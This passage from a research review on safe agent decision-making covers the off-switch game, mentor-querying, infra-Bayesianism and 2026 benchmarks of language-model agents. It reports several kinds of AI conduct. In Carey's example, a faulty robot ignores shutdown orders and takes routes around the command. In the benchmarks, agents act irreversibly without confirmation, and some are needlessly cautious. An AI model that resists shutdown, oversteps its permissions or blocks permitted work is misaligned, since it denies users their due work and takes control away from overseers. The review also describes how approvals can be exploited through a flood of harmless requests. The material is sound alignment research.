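1. They take an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor when it sees the right answer every round, and let it see the answer in only a random sample of rounds. The number of mistakes grows, but by a limited amount.
2. They add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which makes the remaining mistakes cheap enough for the total risk to approach zero.
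3. They show that the same algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last step works because the guarantee on risk holds for every admissible risk function. For any group of states, there is such a function with catastrophe defined as landing outside that group. Applying the guarantee to every group shows that the agent is about as likely as the mentor to end up in any of them. The total loss of reward is at most $T+1$ times the bound from the second step.

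Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the share of steps with a question and the average loss of reward per step shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$:

| Features ($n$) | Value after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The numbers are so large because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from recorded data would help a lot. They also concede that the algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. For example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots look alike on an X-ray, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the detector would have to treat them as different.

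The mentor's skill also limits what the theorem guarantees. Plaut and colleagues note that Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 work gives a stronger guarantee for a finite number of situations. Her agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

### Deferring without pessimism

Even an agent that maximises expected value may have reason to ask for help. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

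Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which:

| Choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 4 | −20 |
| Ask, at no cost | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Ask, at a cost of 5 | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If asking is free, a robot does at least as well in expectation by asking a rational person as by acting without asking or switching itself off, because the person vetoes the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this, and also that asking is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The person's answer has to depend on the action's value, because if it were random, asking would never beat the better of the other two options.

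If asking lowers the outcome's value by 5, the expected-value robot acts. A maximin robot that considers both values possible and ignores their probabilities switches itself off, because that guarantees 0, while asking could yield −5. It asks only if its designers rule out switching off. A less pessimistic robot might think the chance that the action is good lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Its worst-case expected values are −2 for acting, 1 for asking and 0 for switching off, so it asks. Widening the range of probabilities a robot considers plausible can therefore move it from acting to asking, and then to switching itself off.

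### When the person or the robot is wrong

If asking carries no penalty and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, asking has an expected value of $8 - 12e$ in the example. The robot does better to act on its own once the person is wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. A robot that is certain of its goal defers only to a person who never makes mistakes.

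*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and errors as unrealistic. It solves the game for arbitrary assumptions about both and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

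Errors in the robot's beliefs are harder to deal with. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. It then expects either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the person could tell it about $\theta$ would change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, the robot ignores an instruction to shut down and loses 50 points. This loss is large enough to make the person's expected payoff from the whole game negative.

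Maximin wouldn't help here. The faulty robot's worst case for the risky action is 2, because the true reward is outside its plausible set.

A shutdown command that the robot can't override does help. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the command doesn't work, it will take that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. Carey also tried giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing, but then the robot avoided the command for even a trivial gain.

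*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this type obeys shutdown requests under certain conditions. These include that the agent knows everything the person observes, and that the person never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better. Both conditions are hard to meet when a person is supervising an unfamiliar system.

### Choosing which side effects to ask about

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) examines how an agent should choose its questions when it can ask only a few. In its example, a robot has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The shortest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows it may change some features of the building and must not change others. It treats any feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the user says otherwise, so its fallback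 is the best route that changes only features it knows it may change.

Their algorithm first discards features that no best route would ever change, whatever the user's answers, such as a box in a far corner. It then picks a single question about at most $k$ of the remaining features. Suppose the robot may ask about one feature, and it has these routes:

| Route | Value | Needs permission for |
|---|---|---|
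| Slow | 2 | nothing |
| Through the door | 7 | the door |
| Across the carpet | 10 | the carpet |

Maximin gives the robot no reason to ask anything. The worst answer to either question is "no", which leaves it with the slow route, as if it had not asked. Minimax regret compares each question with the best one the robot could have asked. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is forbidden and the door was allowed, so it gets 2 when it could have had 7, a regret of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst outcome is that the door is forbidden and the carpet was allowed, so it gets 2 when it could have had 10, a regret of 8. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, which has the smaller worst-case regret.

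In simulations with ten carpets on a small grid, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm always found the question with the lowest maximum regret. A simpler method that added features one at a time often matched it when $k$ was small but did worse as $k$ grew. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they study a robot that knows of no safe route. The robot tries to find one with as few questions as possible, or to prove that none exists.

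Minimax regret can also be a better rule than maximin for choosing how the agent acts between questions. In the experiments of *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent learned its reward by asking questions. Minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than maximin policies but took longer to compute.

### Whether language-model agents ask

Language-model agents now send emails, delete files and buy things, and several 2026 benchmarks measure whether they check first. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests ten models on 156 short scenarios, many in pairs that differ in one respect. In one such pair, an agent told to clean up generated files would either move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it, or delete it permanently.

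Three computer-science students judged when an agent should act. The table compares some of the models with the students' majority view. "Held back" includes asking for permission, asking for information and refusing.

| Model | Acted when it should have held back | Held back when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
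| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Models with similar rates of needless caution differed a lot in how often they overstepped. The students often disagreed with one another, so these figures are rough. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, though some of the pairs also differed in other ways.

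These judgments concern actions that somebody else proposed. When Pochampally gave the models tools and had them carry out 48 of the tasks, every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks, although it could have asked in all of them. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. But it suggests that testing judgment alone makes agents look more careful than they are.

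Asking late can be as bad as not asking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should finish one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while 13 models did so in fewer than half. An agent acting at random would get at most 25% of pairs right. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking an irreversible step. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled first, found no suitable replacement and reported that the rebooking had failed.

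Clear rules help some models. When Pochampally specified exactly when to ask, the three models she tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A small model did much worse on longer tasks. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) told Qwen3-4B to confirm before any irreversible action, but it took 94 such actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. Further training eliminated the violations on those tasks, but the improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar tools because the model had learned to associate confirming with particular tool names.

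### The person who has to answer

Frequent questions may tire the person who answers them. Zhang and colleagues rejected asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious to the user", but they assumed this without measuring it. The experiments with language models didn't measure it either, because they used scripts instead of human users. Pochampally's script gave the same approval in reply to every question, and Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated user confirmed whatever the agent proposed.

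In the off-switch example, if the person approves everything without reading, asking is worth 4 points, the same as acting, minus the points lost to the interruption. Someone who wanted a harmful action approved could encourage this habit by getting the agent to send many harmless requests first. The guarantees in Plaut and colleagues' work assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed, so they don't cover a mentor who becomes careless after many questions. With ten features, their bound allows the agent to ask in about half of the first million steps.

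## Infra-Bayesianism and the objections to worst-case choice

An agent with no mentor to ask has to rely on its own models, and in practice none of them is exactly true. The world contains the agent and other agents at least as complicated, so the agent cannot hold a complete model of it. The problem arises even in simple games. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that learns to do well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself. If so, at least one player faces an opponent whose strategy they had ruled out, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

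Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (posting as Vanessa and Diffractor) proposed infra-Bayesianism for this situation in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Its hypotheses are deliberately incomplete. Each is a set of probability distributions that share some property, for example that every second bit in a sequence is 0. An agent can use that property without having any beliefs about the other bits. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set.

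### Describing only part of the world

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves in ways nobody can predict. A hypothesis therefore specifies the expected total but not the split.

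Suppose each light has an 80-second cycle. If the lights are red for 60 seconds on the beach road and 20 on the cinema road, drivers wait an average of 22.5 seconds on the first and 2.5 on the second. The worst case for this setting is that everyone goes to the beach. With 40 seconds of red on each road, the average wait is 10 seconds no matter how many drivers take each road, so an infra-Bayesian program that considers only these drivers chooses the equal setting.

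In Kosoy's general problem, the agent chooses an action in each round, and an opponent picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that action. The agent sees the outcome but doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$T \cdot \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where $h^*(x)$ is the set of distributions that the true hypothesis allows for action $x$. The comparison is with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the opponent will do. For hypotheses defined by linear constraints, Kosoy proved that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

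To learn this quickly, the agent has to be optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm starts by assuming that the opponent has very few options. It repeats the action with the best worst case under that assumption. If the assumption rules out the average outcome, the algorithm allows the opponent more options and chooses again. Such corrections soon become rare. The optimistic warehouse robot tried its new grip for the same reason.

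### How far the guarantees reach

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory to many other kinds of problem, including tasks with several steps. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ situations and $A$ actions, their regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average regret per episode now takes about four times as many episodes instead of eight. They also point out that an environment may satisfy several hypotheses at once, in which case the agent does at least about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees.

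Their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for linear problems in which the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. Their first version had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and the language model GPT-6 Astra reduced this to $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, the problem is NP-hard. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis then has no efficient way to find its best action, unless P = NP.

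The agent still needs a true hypothesis, though an incomplete one is much easier to supply than an exact model. If the only true hypothesis is very vague, the guaranteed reward may be very low. These bounds also assume that each round or episode offers the same opportunities as the last, so the agent can recover from its mistakes. They would not apply to an agent whose first experiment could be fatal.

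### A plan that the agent abandons

Maximin can make an agent abandon its own plan when it learns something new. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and someone will tell it whether the ball is yellow before it has to commit itself. If the agent updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, its worst-case chances of winning are:

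| Bet | Before any news | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent plans to bet on "black or yellow" but switches after learning that the ball is not yellow, because the worst case changes. Beforehand, fewer black balls would mean more yellow ones, which also win, but once yellow is ruled out, the bet loses if there are no black balls.

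Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so an agent that switches whenever it isn't yellow has in effect chosen "red or yellow" and halved its guaranteed chance of winning. An agent that foresaw this would give up as much as a third of the prize to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown.

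### Counting what would have happened

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the switch by keeping a record of value from the outcomes that the news ruled out. After hearing "not yellow", the agent does not rescale the remaining probabilities in each distribution to add up to one. It keeps them as they were and adds a constant, the expected winnings if the ball had been yellow. With $y$ yellow balls, the two bets are worth

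$$\text{black: } \frac{60-y}{90} + \frac{y}{90} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{red: } \frac{30}{90} + \frac{y}{90} \ge \frac{1}{3}$$

so the agent still bets on black. If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would be zero, black would be worth 0 in the worst case and red 1/3, and the agent would choose red, as it would have planned. A final rescaling of the whole set doesn't affect the ranking.

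The drawback is that prizes the agent can no longer win affect its choice. In both versions it knows the ball is red or black and faces the same two bets, but it chooses differently. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that anyone who wants to keep Ellsberg's preferences and also stick to their plans can't avoid this. They also show that a consistent update may have to depend on which options were available, including ones the agent turned down. The agent's beliefs then can't be separated from its goals and past choices, whereas under Bayes' rule they can.

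Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, still update each distribution separately but change the set. They prove that plans stay consistent if the set is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the news with other members' probabilities after the news. In the urn, the chance of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red given "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must therefore include a distribution in which red is certain. The worst-case value of "black or yellow" is then 0, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never changes its mind, but it achieves this consistency by ignoring its knowledge that only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

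Epstein and Schneider accept that requiring consistency may be limiting. Hill (2020) argues that the usual definition of consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict. For an agent that knows the make-up of the urn and can carry out a plan, infra-Bayesian updating seems the better choice because it preserves the 2/3 guarantee.

### Improbable disasters

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin ignores how unlikely the worst case is. His example was a New Yorker who can take a tedious job at home or a much better one in Chicago. The flight to Chicago might crash, so someone following maximin would take the tedious job.

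This is an objection to Wald's version of the rule, which depends only on outcomes. A rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value can take the known frequency of crashes into account. If the jobs are worth 40 and 100 and death is worth minus a million, flying is the better choice under this rule as long as the highest plausible chance of a crash is below about one in 17,000. But a similar objection applies to this rule, because it takes no account of how plausible that highest estimate is.

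In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues used the first working infra-Bayesian agent to measure how much reward worst-case choice can lose. The agent chose between two arms, one of which gave 1 point with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the arm more likely to give a point also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The agent took the worst case over whether the world was risky, but used ordinary probabilities for which arm was more likely to give a point.

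| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Pessimism helped a lot when the Bayesian agent's probabilities were badly wrong, and made no difference when they were right and most worlds were risky. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost far more than the Bayesian agent. Even if 1.5% of the Bayesian agent's runs each lost 1,000 points, its average loss would rise by only about 15 points. The experiment therefore supports Harsanyi's point when the probabilities are good, and supports pessimism when they may be badly wrong in the dangerous direction.

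Hurwicz's criterion is less extreme because it divides the weight between the worst case and the best. *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020) describes a generalisation that spreads the weight over every case from best to worst. After 20 trials, the warehouse robot's new grip was worth between about 30 and 90 points, against 50 for the familiar one. Under Hurwicz's criterion, a robot that gave the best case a weight of just over a third would try the new grip, but it would no longer be guaranteed at least 50 points.

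### When every option is dangerous

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything. Either banning or approving a drug may cause deaths, so a rule against taking any such risk leaves regulators with no permissible choice.

Maximin avoids this contradiction because it compares worst cases instead of forbidding them. If approval could lead to at most 100 deaths and a ban to at most 1,000, maximin recommends approval. But it gives no guidance when the worst cases are equally bad. Suppose two projects would be worth 60 and 80, but both would be worth 0 if a meteor destroyed the Earth. If the plausible set includes the meteor, both projects have a worst case of 0. If a last holiday would be worth 5 even if the meteor struck, maximin recommends the holiday, however unlikely the meteor is.

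Infra-Bayesianism can avoid this problem because it can combine hypotheses using ordinary probabilities as well as by taking a minimum. If the meteor has a probability of 10%, the projects are worth 54 and 72, so the holiday has to be very good to match them. Someone still has to decide which uncertainties to assign probabilities and which to handle by worst case.

### Where the set ends

That decision can change what an agent does. Cohen and Hutter's agent switched from the shortcut to the usual route when $\beta$ rose from 0.8 to 0.9. The warehouse robot adopts its new grip after 185 trials if its margin is right 95% of the time, after 265 at 99% and after 381 at 99.9%, and no fact about the grip determines which of these levels to use.

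Bayesian agents have a similar problem with their prior probabilities. Aryal and colleagues give an example in which one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Maximin needs only these ranges to choose the second arm, whereas a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior. A uniform prior would also favour the second arm. But if the probabilities can change in every round, the maximin agent sticks to the second arm even if the first keeps paying more, because past results don't narrow the ranges for the next round.

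Maccheroni and colleagues' rule penalises models more as they become less plausible, instead of using a sharp cutoff between models inside and outside the set. A small change in the penalty then changes an option's value only slightly, but the designers still have to choose the penalty.

### Threats and false alarms

A false alarm can easily add a frightening possibility to the plausible set. Suppose a ferry company earns 100 points by sailing, or 40 by sending its cargo by road. An anonymous caller says there is a bomb on the ferry, which would make sailing worth −1,000. If the company follows maximin and can't rule out a bomb, it sends the cargo by road, so the caller can stop the ferry every day by phoning. A company that maximised expected value would sail unless it thought the chance of a bomb was above about 5.5%.

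Threats work the same way. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to do 100 points of damage and may or may not be bluffing. A maximin agent will pay any demand below 100, while an expected-value maximiser that assigns the damage a 10% chance will pay at most 10.

Minimax regret, which Zhang and colleagues used to choose a robot's questions, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This gives partial protection. Paying a demand of $D$ has a regret of $D$ if the threat was a bluff, and refusing has a regret of $100 - D$ if it was real, so an agent that doesn't randomise pays only demands below 50. The rule also ignores the meteor when the agent's actions would make no difference. It doesn't help the ferry company, because sailing has a possible regret of 1,040 and using the road only 60, so the rule still picks the road.

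Minimax regret can also be manipulated by adding options:

| Option | Payoff in scenario 1 | Payoff in scenario 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret once C is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 8 | – | 10 |

The agent chooses A over B, but switches to B when someone offers C, which it doesn't want. Maximin picks B either way.

Commitment works better against blackmailers who choose their victims. If a blackmailer demands 30 and threatens only people who would pay, a policy of refusing costs nothing and a policy of paying costs 30. But the agent has to keep to its policy when a threat arrives. If it reconsiders at that point, it will pay 30 to avoid a possible loss of 100, and a blackmailer who foresees this will threaten it. Infra-Bayesian updating is designed to keep an agent to the plan it would have chosen beforehand. *Fundamentals of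 Infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to problems where standard decision theories fail, including XOR blackmail, in which the demand comes from someone who can predict the recipient's response.

But a maximin agent also chooses its commitments by their worst case. If the plausible set includes a blackmailer who threatens everyone and always carries out the threat, the agent could lose 100 by refusing and would lose 30 by paying, so it commits to paying. Blackmailers therefore have a reason to seem indifferent to how their victims respond.

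Another defence is to let evidence narrow the set. If the ferry company has received $n$ bomb warnings and all were false, it can be 95% confident that the chance of a real bomb is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. After 54 false alarms, this limit is below 5.5%, and even a company that assumes the highest plausible chance will sail. The calculation assumes that each warning is equally likely to be real and independent of the rest. A caller who plans to plant a bomb can break that assumption by making 54 false calls first.
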